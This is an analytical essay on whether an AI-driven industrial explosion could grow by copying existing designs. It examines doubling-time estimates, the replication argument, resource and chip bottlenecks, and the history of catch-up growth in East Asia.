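# Would an AI-driven industrial explosion mostly copy known designs?

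## The argument and its premises

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of very rapid growth in physical production that would begin once machines can build more machines without human labour. The idea comes from a wider debate about the economic effects of advanced AI. Much of that debate concerns an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. An industrial explosion would take place in factories, mines and power plants. It requires AI that can run them as well as people do, but not AI that improves itself.

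Human labour holds such growth back today because manufacturers can order more machines but not more workers, and each extra machine adds less when there are fewer people to run it. If AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies, industry could build its own workforce, and so make everything it needs to grow. Researchers disagree about how fast it would grow, and about whether it could grow by making more of the same things or only by inventing new ones.

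### Three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the process into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note. They care about speed partly for military reasons, because a fast expansion could put a country that leads in AI and robotics far ahead of its rivals.

The process starts with AI-directed human labour, in which people do the physical work and AI tells them how. Workers might wear cameras so that an AI system can watch them, advise them from moment to moment and reorganise whole factories based on what it sees. Forethought puts the gain at roughly tenfold: about twofold from bringing ordinary workers closer to the best ones, threefold from running ordinary firms as well as the best firms, and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. This gain comes only once, because human bodies can work only so fast.

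Autonomous robot factories follow as robots take over the physical work. A network of factories makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and the network can produce a second network even if no single robot can copy itself. Forethought says that, ignoring resource limits, the number of robots would grow at a constant rate if robot technology stood still. It expects growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make.

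The last stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that assemble a wide range of structures. Small things tend to reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought infers from such cases that doubling in days or weeks is a reasonable upper bound on speed. Nobody has built general-purpose machines of this kind, so this stage would depend on invention from the start. The claim that the expansion would mostly copy existing designs can therefore apply only to the robot factories.

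### The one-year estimate

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Forethought thinks a doubling might take on the order of a year with current physical technology and plentiful AI to direct it. Forethought reaches this estimate in two ways.

One way to estimate how long factories take to produce their own value is to compare their output with their cost. A $1 billion factory that produces $0.5 billion of new equipment a year takes two years. US manufacturing in 2022 produced about $2.6 trillion of value with about $5.4 trillion of physical capital (printed as "billions" in the note), which also gives about two years. Slow construction and the cost of labour would lengthen this time, while round-the-clock operation would shorten it. Forethought then assumes that very capable AI management would cut the time by a further factor of two to four, and estimates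 a year or less.

The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and does twice as much per hour as the average worker, would produce six times as much, or $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes existing factories whose owners spread the cost over perhaps ten years. If the robot population doubles every year, the cost of new factories has to be recovered within a year, so the factory cost in each robot rises tenfold. Correcting for this and adding a penalty for building in a hurry raises the estimate to one to two years. It falls back to about one year if AI replaces the human planning and engineering that robot makers now pay for. Forethought gives this method less weight.

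In both calculations, the machines as people run them today would need closer to two years, and cheaper or better thinking supplies the rest of the speed. The first calculation also covers only manufacturing, omitting the mines and power plants behind it. The note's answer also varies, from a year in its main text to "a few years, rather than months or decades" at the end of its appendix. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher whose work influenced much of this literature, gave a shorter estimate two years earlier in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He made the same tenfold correction for factory costs but still expected robots to double in less than a year, because he thought mass production and the elimination of wages would offset it. However, he included ordinary technical improvement among the savings, so his figure does not assume frozen technology.

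*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) also gets a doubling time of about a year, using US government data on what each industry buys from the others. Here, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.

### What doubling implies

Output that grows at a continuous rate g has a doubling time of ln 2 / g, or about 0.693 / g. With annual compounding, an economy that grows by 3.5 per cent a year doubles in about 20 years, and one that grows by 30 per cent a year doubles in about 2.6. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use 30 per cent as their threshold for "explosive" growth in gross world product, which is measured in money. Binder counts physical output because he expects prices to collapse once machines make everything.

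Tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings, hundredfold growth 6.6 and thousandfold growth 10, however long each doubling takes. The table shows how many years each amount of growth takes at several doubling times.

| Growth in output | Doublings | Doubling every year | Every 2 years | Every 6 years | Every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 20 | 66 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13 | 40 | 133 |
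| 1,000 times | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 200 |

Rapid industrial growth would use up raw materials quickly. A deposit that would last 200 years at today's rate of use would last about seven if use doubled every year.

### The four premises

The case for copying borrows a distinction from the economics of development. Catch-up growth is the growth of an economy that adopts technology already in use elsewhere. Frontier growth is the growth of an economy that already uses the best available technology and must invent to raise productivity. Two more terms are needed. A known design is a product or process that somebody already makes or runs at commercial scale, and a copy is another unit of a known design, built from the same inputs. The argument then runs:

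1. Economies that adopted existing technology have grown much faster than economies that had to invent.
2. They grew faster because they did not have to invent.
3. An automated economy could expand by building more of what already exists.
4. Known designs stay usable as output multiplies.

If all four premises hold, an industrial explosion would proceed as fast as known designs could be copied, and the slow growth of today's richest countries would be a poor guide to its pace.

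This four-step version of the argument is a reconstruction. Binder, Shulman, and Davidson and Hadshar each defend parts of it, but none of them presents all four steps.

The history in premise 1 comes up in the debate as the example of China. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that Chinese catch-up growth reached about 10 per cent a year over a sustained period, and about 15 per cent at its peak. They offer this as a precedent for fast growth in general and do not say that an automated economy would be catching up with anything. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the American think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes this passage and replies that China started "from a much lower base", and that a passenger who survives a car's acceleration from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds would not survive 60 to 600. The reply is about whether laws and institutions could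 withstand the pace, and it does not settle why China grew quickly. A simpler problem is that an economy growing at 10 per cent a year doubles in about seven years, and one growing at 15 per cent in about five, so a doubling time of one year would need other evidence even if the analogy with China were perfect.

The Foundation for American Innovation supports premise 2 but draws the opposite conclusion from it. It holds that countries' growth rates diverge because some adopt technology later than others, and that technology and institutions set living standards in the long run. It argues that AI would give the economy a new, higher frontier. Growth would be fast while the economy approached that frontier, then slow again. On this view, catch-up growth is a poor model for lasting growth because it ends when there is nothing left to adopt.

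Whether that reply succeeds depends on premise 3, the part of the argument with the most explicit theory. Erdil and Besiroglu start from a standard production function, Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, where Y is output, L labour, K capital such as machines and buildings, and A the state of technology. Suppose L is fixed, as it nearly is when only people can work. Doubling the capital then multiplies output by 2^0.3, a gain of 23 per cent, and each further gain of 23 per cent requires another doubling of capital. Now suppose investors can also buy labour, in the form of AI. If L and K both double, output doubles too, even though A stays the same. Economists call this the replication argument, since a second set of the same inputs should yield a second set of the same outputs. In their model, output grows by more than 30 per cent a year without any technological progress if an AI worker costs about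 $15,000 and the economy saves at least a fifth of its output. The $15,000 covers only computing and electricity, so we can learn little from this result about the cost of robot bodies.

Binder makes the same point against the economists' rule that growth at the frontier needs new ideas. He argues that the rule assumes workers can't be manufactured, and that an economy that builds its own workers can grow by building more of them.

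This also shows where the comparison with catch-up growth is inexact. A country that catches up raises its output per worker, and its growth slows as it nears the level of the leading countries. An automated economy that copies itself adds workers without changing the output of each one, so it has no leader to catch up with. The Foundation for American Innovation's point about convergence therefore does not apply directly, and neither does the historical record as support for copying. Premise 3 can hold without premises 1 and 2, though the history could add evidence that large-scale construction is fast when the designs already exist.

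Shulman does not himself draw the comparison with catch-up growth. In the economic discussion in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a long interview from 2024, his precedents are duckweed and fruit flies, American war production in the 1940s, and companies such as Tesla and Amazon that grew by 30 to 50 per cent a year. He also notes that Japan, with many times Singapore's population, can have a much larger economy by "just duplicating and expanding". This is premise 3, stated without reference to the history of development. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, doubted the example of the companies, because a growing firm can hire workers trained elsewhere and buy equipment made elsewhere, whereas a whole economy would have to train the workers and make the equipment itself. Shulman replied that Tesla bought so many batteries that its suppliers had to expand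 as well. His reply addresses batteries, but Tesla still drew on a vast economy that was not doubling. He comes closest to discussing catch-up growth in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, where he describes an AI coach, speaking through a phone and headset, that raises poorly paid workers' productivity five or ten times, towards rich-country levels. That example applies to the stage in which people still do the physical work.

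### The objection from scale

The production function above has no term for ore, land or fuel. A second factory needs a second supply of copper and electricity, and the replication argument depends on the assumption that this supply is available. That assumption is explicit in premise 4, which critics challenge most strongly.

The historian Ian Morris, whom the Foundation for American Innovation quotes, applies the objection to ordinary growth. At 3.5 per cent a year, the world economy would be about 30 times larger in a century, and Morris says nobody can take what exists and "pump it up with a bike pump and make it 30 times bigger". He argues that there are not enough resources of the kinds now in use, so something profound would have to change. His objection is about the economy's size, so it applies however fast the economy grows. An economy that doubled every year would grow thirtyfold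 in just under five years, and changes that would otherwise have a century to arrive would have to arrive in that time. If those changes required new designs, and new designs came at their usual pace, growth would slow to the pace of invention.

Defenders have two sorts of answer. Some dispute the shortage. Binder holds that there are enough minerals for economies far larger than today's and that only oil would truly run short. Industry could then switch to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, with some loss of speed. These substitutes are known designs that do the same job from other inputs, so this answer leaves premise 4 largely intact. Shulman concedes more in the 80,000 Hours interview, because he expects "improved mining technology" to extract metal from poorer ores. That may mean only better operation of familiar equipment, or processes that nobody has yet shown to work.

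The other answer is that AI would invent quickly anyway. Binder assumes frozen technology, but he expects that assumption to fail long before minerals run out, because within a few doublings AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and would transform production. Shulman also counts faster innovation as a source of growth, alongside the physical duplication of industry. People who give this answer can still forecast that output would double every year, but they give up the claim that it would do so with known designs.

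It also changes how strong premise 4 needs to be. If the expansion will eventually depend on new inventions, known designs need to remain usable only until those inventions are in commercial production. If "a few" doublings means two to four, which is a generous reading, the economy would by then be four to sixteen times its present size. A fifth doubling would bring it to roughly Morris's thirtyfold. A shortage that begins at tenfold growth could therefore arrive before the inventions meant to relieve it, while one that begins at a thousandfold might never matter.

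## What counts as copying a design

Shulman's "improved mining technology" counts as a known design only if it means miners running a familiar process more carefully. Four grades of novelty help separate such cases.

| Grade | Meaning | Example | What the builders do not yet know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Another unit of a known design, built from the same inputs | A second factory for the same copper cable | Local details, such as the state of the ground |
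| Known substitute | A different known design that does the same job from other inputs | Aluminium cable in place of copper | How to fit it to the equipment around it |
| Scale-up | Taking a design that works in a laboratory or pilot plant into commercial production | A new type of battery, so far made only in small batches | Whether it will be reliable and affordable in volume |
| Invention | Developing a product or process that nobody has yet shown to work | A cheap way to extract copper from ordinary rock | Whether it will work at all |

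Premise 4 holds only if copies and known substitutes are enough. Both are already in commercial use, so builders can estimate their cost and construction time from existing plants. Scale-up and invention can fail, and builders can't estimate from existing plants how long they will take.

Known substitutes may still have drawbacks. Aluminium conducts about 61 per cent as well as copper of the same thickness, so an aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, though it weighs half as much. The extra thickness hardly matters in overhead power lines, most of which already use aluminium. In a compact motor, thicker windings need a larger housing, and engineers may have to redesign the machine around it. So aluminium can be a known substitute for copper in one product but not in another.

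### The replication argument

The economic case for copying depends on a difference between ideas and objects. If one factory uses a tonne of steel, no other factory can use the same tonne, but any number of factories can use the same design at once. Economists call the steel a rival input and the design a nonrival one. In a review of Paul Romer's work, Jones (2019) applies this distinction to the replication argument: a firm that builds a second computer factory across the street needs a second set of workers and materials, but it does not have to invent the computer again.

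Let A stand for knowledge, X for the full list of rival inputs, and F(A, X) for the output they produce. Then F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), so doubling the rival inputs with the same knowledge doubles output. Doubling useful knowledge as well would more than double output, which is why Romer's theory ties rising income per person to new ideas. An industrial explosion by copying requires only that output grow in proportion to X while A stays fixed.

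In *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?*, Romer (1990) derives this principle from the assumption that the same starting conditions produce the same events. He calls that assumption both "a statement of faith" and a definition of which conditions are relevant. If a second factory produces less than the first, we conclude that some relevant input differed, so the shortfall can't refute the principle. The principle also doesn't establish whether anyone can double all the inputs.

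X includes land, ore and energy. In Jones's example of an antibiotic made from rare ingredients, a second laboratory doubles production only if it has an identical collection of ingredients. Romer accepts that an economy cannot replicate all its activities at once, because some inputs are in fixed supply. He dismisses this as "a red herring" because he is explaining why companies with expensive designs cannot sell at the cost of making one more unit, and for that it is enough that a single activity could double by taking inputs from others. His answer doesn't help here, because an economy that doubles as a whole has no other activities to take inputs from.

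How much a fixed input matters depends on how well other inputs can replace it. Suppose output equals A × M^0.9 × R^0.1, where M is machines of all kinds, including robots, and R is a natural resource in fixed supply. Doubling the machines then raises output by 87 per cent instead of 100. A hundredfold rise in output takes 167 times as many machines. If the economy always reinvests the same share of its output, growth will by then have slowed modestly, with the doubling time rising from one year to 20 months. But the formula applies only if extra machines can always make up for the missing resource. If every unit of output needs a fixed amount of the resource, growth stops when the supply stops growing. Known substitutes matter so much to the argument because they keep an economy from reaching that limit.

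Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that doubling works only if all physical inputs double together, but they think limits on those inputs are unlikely to arrive soon enough to prevent explosive growth. For example, only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up, which they treat as room for roughly a hundredfold expansion. The ratio is closer to 67, or about six doublings, and the remaining land includes the world's farms and forests. This is a fair estimate of available space, but it does not show that builders could supply every site with copper.

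People might not want so many copies of existing products. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that, if resources allowed, raising average living standards in most countries to those of the richest residents would multiply output by orders of magnitude without new technology. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Known consumer goods could therefore absorb more than three doublings of output, and factories that build other factories could absorb more.

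### What a copy requires

In practice, a builder can make a true copy only with complete knowledge of the process, the same inputs and the same operating conditions.

Complete knowledge includes skills that nobody has written down, usually called *tacit knowledge*. A technician may know from the sound of a pump that it is about to fail, for example. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, study the period in which a manufacturer takes a process from small, laboratory-like conditions to high volume. They observe that how a factory runs a process at volume differs in many ways from the written recipe, and they call removing these differences "learning". A laboratory experiment, *Tacit knowledge transfer and spillover learning in ramp-ups* (2019), found that people carried lessons from one production start to the next, and examined how watching and imitating others affected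 this.

History also suggests that workers carry skill with them. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and prohibited the export of machinery. Erdil and Besiroglu recount that workers, machines and blueprints still left the country from the 1780s until Britain gave up the policy in the 1840s. Although the ban failed, Britain would have had little reason to stop workers from leaving if it had thought machines and drawings were enough for other countries to copy its industry.

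AI could make this kind of knowledge much easier to reproduce. A factory has to train each new worker, but a company could train an AI once to run a production line and then use it on every later copy of that line. The AI would still have to learn the skill, perhaps by watching workers through the cameras that Forethought imagines them wearing. Companies might not cooperate. Romer mentions turbine-blade designs that General Electric valued at more than $200 million, and a firm with secrets like that has good reason to keep an outsider's AI out of its factories.

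The inputs must match in purity and shape as well as in name, and the surroundings can matter too. In chip-making, changes in barometric pressure or rinse-water temperature can affect the result. Copies can also alter each other's operating conditions. For example, ten identical power stations on one river do not all receive equally cold cooling water, because the upstream stations warm it.

### Solar lines, steel mills and larger plants

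A second solar-panel production line is close to a pure copy of the first. The maker can buy the same machines from the same suppliers, use the same silicon, glass and aluminium, and expect the same panels. Most panels also contain silver, which carries current off the cell. One more line hardly affects the silver market, but thousands more might need silver faster than mines could supply it. The maker would then have to switch to a cell with little or no silver, which counts as a known substitute if somebody already sells it in volume. So the grade of novelty depends partly on how many lines are built.

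Poorer ore changes a steel mill's inputs but may not require changes to the mill itself, because mining companies already grind low-grade iron ore, separate out the iron-rich part and form it into pellets. If those pellets match the ones made from better ore, the furnace is still a copy. The mine and grinding plant count as a known substitute. If the ore contains 30 per cent iron instead of 65, they must handle about twice as much rock per tonne of iron, which takes more machinery and energy but no new design. If the poorer ore contained an impurity that no commercial plant can remove, the mill would need scale-up or invention.

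Building a plant at a size nobody has run commercially is closer to scale-up than to copying. Engineers often prefer one large plant to ten copies of a smaller one because it is cheaper. By a common rule of thumb, a plant's cost is proportional to its capacity raised to the power 0.6, so a plant with ten times the capacity costs about four times as much, while ten copies cost ten times as much. But a tank with ten times the volume has only 4.6 times the surface area. If the reaction inside gives off heat, each square metre of wall has to carry away more than twice as much, and a process that was safe in the small tank may overheat in the large one. The replication argument requires only ten copies, so an economy could avoid this risk by giving up the saving.

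### Chip factories

Chips are harder to copy than any of these. In the 1980s, whenever Intel moved a new process from development into a factory, the yield (the share of chips that work) fell and then slowly recovered. Intel responded with a policy named Copy Exactly. Under this policy, the new factory copied the development plant's equipment, process steps, suppliers, plumbing, clean room and even training methods (Intel, 1998). In a talk published as STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), an Intel executive recalled that the policy extended to the paint and the tiles, and that it annoyed engineers who wanted to adjust the process for their own factory.

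Intel claimed that the yield drop had since disappeared. One earlier transfer had taken about a year to reach the yields of the original line, while two later factories matched them from the start. When a fault appeared in the metal wiring of some chips, engineers traced it to a typing error in a recipe in only a week, because so little else differed between the factories. This is the company's own account, but it is good evidence that exact copying can work even for a very delicate process. Intel also had the advantage of owning the original factory and employing the people who had built it.

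The policy also shows a tension between copying and improving. Terwiesch and Xu note that firms starting up production usually want to change the process recipe while they are still learning to run it. Each change can make a fault harder to trace. If AI kept producing better designs, factories would have to decide how often to switch to a new one, and switching very often could slow construction.

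TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had more trouble when it copied one of its processes in Arizona. It began construction in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, citing a shortage of workers skilled enough to install its equipment, and relied on experienced technicians from Taiwan. Volume production began in late 2024, about three and a half years after construction started, with yields that TSMC described as comparable to those in Taiwan.

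Even a company with all the right people needs the equipment. Makers of the most advanced chips print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML ships a few dozen a year and relies on specialised suppliers, such as the German company Zeiss for the mirrors. The machine is a known design, so making more of them is copying. But making far more would also require copying ASML and its suppliers, and much of the skill for that exists only at those companies.

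### Learning curves

Products often become cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. The formula for a learning curve is C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b), where C(n) is the cost of the nth unit and a larger b means costs fall faster. The cost falls by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−b), each time cumulative output (the total number of units ever made) doubles. If that fraction is 20 per cent, ten doublings lower the cost by almost 90 per cent. In a mature industry, cumulative output can take decades to double. If yearly output doubled every year, cumulative output would soon double about every year too, and costs might fall much faster than they do now.

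The formula gives the size of the saving but not its cause. Some savings come from running the same equipment better. At the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, output per working hour rose by about 2 per cent a year for 15 years without new investment. Gains like these count as copying, because the design stays the same and only the skill of using it improves. Solar panels also became far cheaper as output grew, but much of that saving came from larger factories and newly invented improvements to the cells. A forecast that applies the solar learning curve to an economy with fixed designs therefore implicitly includes new technology.

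Learning also takes up some of a factory's capacity. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* models it as deliberate experiments that displace production. This is a temporary problem for an ordinary company, but in an economy that doubles every year, half of all factories are always less than a year old. If factories averaged only half their normal output in their first year, the whole economy would produce a quarter less than its equipment allows. Exact copying would reduce this loss, since a factory that starts with mature yields needs little of this learning.

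The copying argument holds even if costs don't fall, as long as they don't rise too much. Binder's growth calculation leaves out the efficiencies of larger volume, which makes his estimate more cautious, though his robot price is less cautious because it assumes production on the scale of the car industry. Forethought relies more openly on learning, and expects the growth rate of robots to double after their number has doubled one to five times.

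### Would chips limit annual doubling?

Some people who follow this debate expect chip production to be the main obstacle to doubling industry every year. Chip-making is extremely complex and slow to expand, and it would have to grow enormously because every automated job needs computing. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most, while the US labour force alone was 165 million. On this view, more money might not make factories open much sooner, and chip supply could limit the fourth doubling even if it did not limit the first.

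Binder argues that the chips and robots needed to automate production would be only a small fraction of total output, and that even a tenfold increase in their cost would not change the growth rate much. Erdil and Besiroglu find their own model more sensitive to computing costs. They say explosive growth would look unlikely at 2023 hardware prices if replacing a worker took ten times as much computing as they assume. The two models differ in structure and in their assumed computing prices, so how much chip costs matter remains unsettled.

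The dispute is about bottlenecks as well as cost, because even a cheap part can delay everything that needs it. In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu debate a similar problem in research. Clancy, an economist, compares research to an assembly line that moves only as fast as its slowest worker. Besiroglu answers that computing can expand quickly with investment, and notes that the computation used to train AI systems had doubled every six months over the past decade. But that growth came partly from better chips and larger budgets, so it is weak evidence about how fast anyone could copy chip factories.

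Defenders of fast growth have a better answer to the problem of delay: start more factories at once. If each factory takes three and a half years to build, as in Arizona, and capacity has to double every year, then the capacity under construction must be about ten times the capacity in operation. But if builders spend the money evenly over the construction period, the unfinished factories contain only about three times as much capital as the working ones. For a sector with 1 per cent of the economy's capital, that would be about another 3 per cent of the economy's capital. With two-year construction times, the capacity under construction would fall to three times the capacity in operation.

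Another option is to build older chips. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip when it appeared in 2020, was made with a process that did not need extreme ultraviolet light. Chips like this are a known substitute for newer ones, though they use more electricity for the same computation. Factories making them would not depend on ASML's most advanced machines but would still need much other specialised equipment.

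These answers work better for an economy that is already growing fast than for one about to start. Once enough factories are under construction, new ones can open every month, however long each takes to build. At the beginning, those factories are not yet under construction, so extra spending in the first year mostly pays for factories that open in the third or fourth. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds the same initial delay for robots, whose output cannot rise far above current trends until new factories open. Chips could therefore delay annual doubling by several years, even if they did little to slow it afterwards.

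## Why imitating countries have grown faster than inventing ones

The first two premises of the copying argument are historical ones, that countries adopting existing technology grew faster than countries inventing new technology, and that they did so because they did not have to invent.

The fastest sustained growth on record was in East Asia after the Second World War. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and later China started far behind the United States, and their firms mostly used technology that foreign firms had already developed. The table compares their fastest decades with US growth over the twentieth century, using rounded averages. China's figures come from official statistics, which may overstate its growth.

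| Economy | Period | Yearly growth in total output | Yearly growth in output per head | Doubling time of total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1950–1973 | 9% | 8% | 8 years |
| South Korea | 1963–1990 | 9% | 7% | 8 years |
| Taiwan | 1960–1990 | 9% | 7% | 8 years |
| China | 1978–2010 | 10% | 9% | 7 years |
| United States | 1900–2000 | 3% | 2% | Over 20 years |

Output per head at the frontier has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, and Davidson (2021) sees no sign that this growth is speeding up (*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*). Output per head in the four Asian economies grew roughly four times as fast.

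### The advantage of backwardness

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron gave the best-known explanation for this pattern before most of it had happened. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) compared the European countries that industrialised after Britain and argued that late starters could take over a "backlog of technological innovations" from more advanced countries. The later a country started, the larger the backlog, and the faster it could grow once it began. In *Gerschenkron's Model of Industrialization in the Context of Economic Backwardness*, St John (2021) gives approximate rates of industrial growth that fit this claim: 2 to 3 per cent a year in Britain during its Industrial Revolution, 6 per cent in Germany, and 8 per cent in Russia in the 1890s.

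In Gerschenkron's original theory, fast growth depended on heavy investment as well as borrowed designs. Latecomers lacked things that had helped Britain, such as private savings and people used to factory work, and had to find replacements. Banks or the state could raise the money, and machines could do the work of scarce skilled labour. Latecomers therefore tended to build large plants, use a lot of machinery per worker, and concentrate on heavy industry. St John considers the theory too loosely specified to explain industrialisation convincingly. Comparing a few countries in different decades also can't show how much each cause contributed.

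*Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (Abramovitz, 1986) explains why replacing old machines can raise productivity more in a poorer country than in the leading one. Suppose a factory in the leading country replaces a 20-year-old machine that was the best available when the owner bought it. If technology improves by 2 per cent a year, the new machine is about 1.5 times as productive. A factory in a poorer country also replaces a 20-year-old machine, but that machine was already 40 years out of date when the owner bought it. The new machine is 60 years more advanced, so it is about 3.3 times as productive. The next replacement will bring only the same gain as in the leading country, so Abramovitz expects catch-up growth to slow as the gap closes.

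He adds that a follower needs what he calls "social capability", which includes technical education, experience of running large companies, banks that can finance them, and freedom for new firms to compete with old ones. A country has the potential to grow fast when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced". He admits that nobody knows exactly what social capability means or how to measure it, so it can be used to explain away any country that doesn't fit the theory.

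Among the 16 industrial countries Abramovitz studied from 1870 to 1979, those that started with lower productivity grew faster, with a rank correlation of −0.97 between starting productivity and growth. But the pattern was much weaker before the Second World War, and it reversed between 1938 and 1950, when the war did more damage to the poorer countries. It became very strong only in the quarter-century after the war, when large technological gaps coincided with better education, open trade, heavy investment and a supply of workers leaving farms. Abramovitz notes that his sample is biased because all 16 countries had successfully industrialised.

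### A model of the closing gap

Economists have turned these ideas into simple equations. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, extend a model that Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Fabrizio Zilibotti published in 2006. Let q be a country's level of technology as a fraction of the frontier's. The country's growth rate is then

g = θ × s × q^(−ε) / Γ

where s is the share of output that the country spends on adopting technology, Γ is the cost of that effort, and θ is the country's ability to absorb foreign knowledge, which plays much the same part as social capability. The number ε is positive, and a larger value means that adoption becomes harder more quickly as the gap closes. A country far behind the frontier has a small q, so q^(−ε) is large and each dollar spent on adoption brings more growth.

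In the long run, the country settles at a level q* where it grows as fast as the frontier. Adoption gets harder as the country approaches the frontier, so it grows faster than the frontier when it is below q* and slower when it is above. When θ, s and Γ stay constant, the equation simplifies to g = g_W × (q*/q)^ε, where g_W is the growth rate of the frontier.

For example, suppose the frontier grows by 2 per cent a year, ε is 1, and a country that starts at 20 per cent of the frontier is heading for 80 per cent. Its growth rate is 2 per cent × 0.8/q, which is 8 per cent at the start. Its distance from that final position shrinks by 2 per cent a year.

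| Years elapsed | Technology relative to the frontier | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8% |
| 20 | 40% | 4% |
| 55 | 60% | 2.7% |
| 90 | 70% | 2.3% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but Japan followed a similar course. Its output per head grew by about 8 per cent a year until 1973 and by about 3 per cent a year over the next two decades, although higher oil prices caused part of the slowdown.

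The model deliberately leaves out capital. Output rises only when firms start making kinds of goods that are new to the country, and Acemoglu and colleagues stress that having more of one machine is different from having several machines that complement each other. A follower that copies a foreign steel mill is therefore doing something new for its own economy. An industrial explosion by copying would mean building more of what the economy already makes, which would add nothing in this model because the number of workers is fixed. We can use the model to explain why countries that catch up grow quickly and then slow down, but not to predict how quickly an automated economy could duplicate itself.

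### Countries that did not catch up

The backlog of technology is open to every poor country, but most have not grown like South Korea. Mali's output per head was about a fifth of Britain's around 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, even though Mali now has two more centuries of foreign inventions to choose from. If the size of the backlog determined growth, the poorest countries would be growing fastest.

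The model allows for this because countries can settle at very different levels. If ε is 1, a country with half the ability to absorb knowledge ends up with half the technology level, other things being equal. Once a country settles at 10 per cent of the frontier, it grows by only 2 per cent a year, however many designs are available to it. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes (2004) offer a reason the gap widened after the mid-nineteenth century. As technology came to depend more on science, countries needed a minimum level of skill to keep up, and that minimum rose as the frontier advanced.

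A country can also acquire a technology without using it widely. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018) studied how 25 technologies spread over two centuries. They found that new technologies now reach poor countries much sooner than they used to, but that the gap between how intensively rich and poor countries use them has widened. A poor country whose managers can import the design for one modern factory may still be unable to finance, power and staff a thousand more.

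So premise 1 is true of the most successful adopters but not of adopters in general. Capable AI could supply much of the technical skill that poor countries lacked, but it would not automatically supply investment, a reliable electricity grid, or governments willing to let new firms displace established ones. Without one of these, an automated economy could grow slowly even if it had every design it needed.

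### How much cheaper is imitation?

Premise 2 is harder to defend because copying a product can cost a large share of what it cost to invent. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, examined 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, an imitator spent about 65 per cent as much as the innovator and took about 70 per cent as long. In about one case in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the innovation, often because the innovator had know-how that its rivals had to work out for themselves.

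The savings from imitation are too small to explain East Asian growth. With the same budget, an imitator could introduce about 1.5 times as many products as an innovator. If an economy's growth increased in proportion, growth of 2 per cent a year would rise to 3 per cent, still far below the 7 to 9 per cent per head that the Asian economies achieved.

However, the comparison probably understates how much a follower country can save. Mansfield and colleagues include the cost of production equipment and starting up the factory, which innovators and imitators both pay. They also compare imitators only with successful innovators, which leaves out what other firms spent on failed ideas. Their imitators were competitors who had to reconstruct the product, whereas Asian firms could often buy a licence, a complete set of machines and some training. A company copying its own factory saves even more,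 as Intel did when it duplicated its development plants.

An imitating country also has more designs to choose from. Inventors often have to wait for one discovery before they can make the next. A country with many existing designs left to copy can build steel mills, shipyards and power stations in the same year, even if they were invented decades apart. The main limit on its growth may then be how much it can build, rather than how quickly it can imitate each product.

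### Investment, workers and technology

Economists use a method called growth accounting to estimate how much each of these causes contributed. It starts from the same kind of production function as the replication argument and divides growth as follows:

growth of output = a × growth of capital + (1 − a) × growth of labour + growth of productivity

Here a is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, often about 0.3. Economists can measure the growth of output, capital and labour, though imperfectly. They subtract the contributions of capital and labour from output growth and treat the remainder as productivity growth, which includes better technology but also better management, more efficient use of resources and any errors in the data.

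*The Tyranny of Numbers* (Alwyn Young, 1995) applied this method to Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, and found that most of their growth came from extra capital and labour. South Korean output outside farming grew by 10.3 per cent a year between 1966 and 1990. Young attributed a little over 4 percentage points of this to capital, about 4.5 to more and better-educated workers, and 1.7 to productivity. Productivity grew by about 2 per cent a year in Taiwan and 2.3 per cent in Hong Kong, but only 0.2 per cent in Singapore, where output grew by 8.7 per cent a year.

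The extra inputs included workers and investment. In Singapore, the share of the population with a job rose from 27 to 51 per cent between 1966 and 1990, and investment rose to around 40 per cent of output. In South Korea, the share of the population with a job rose from 27 to 36 per cent, and millions of people left farming for factories and offices.

Moving workers from farms to factories can produce a lot of growth without any new technology. Suppose a factory worker produces four times as much as a farmer, and over 30 years the share of workers in factories rises from 30 to 60 per cent. Average output per worker then rises by 47 per cent, or about 1.3 per cent a year, even if neither farms nor factories improve. This gain also depends on investment in additional factories, and it ends when few farmers are left to move.

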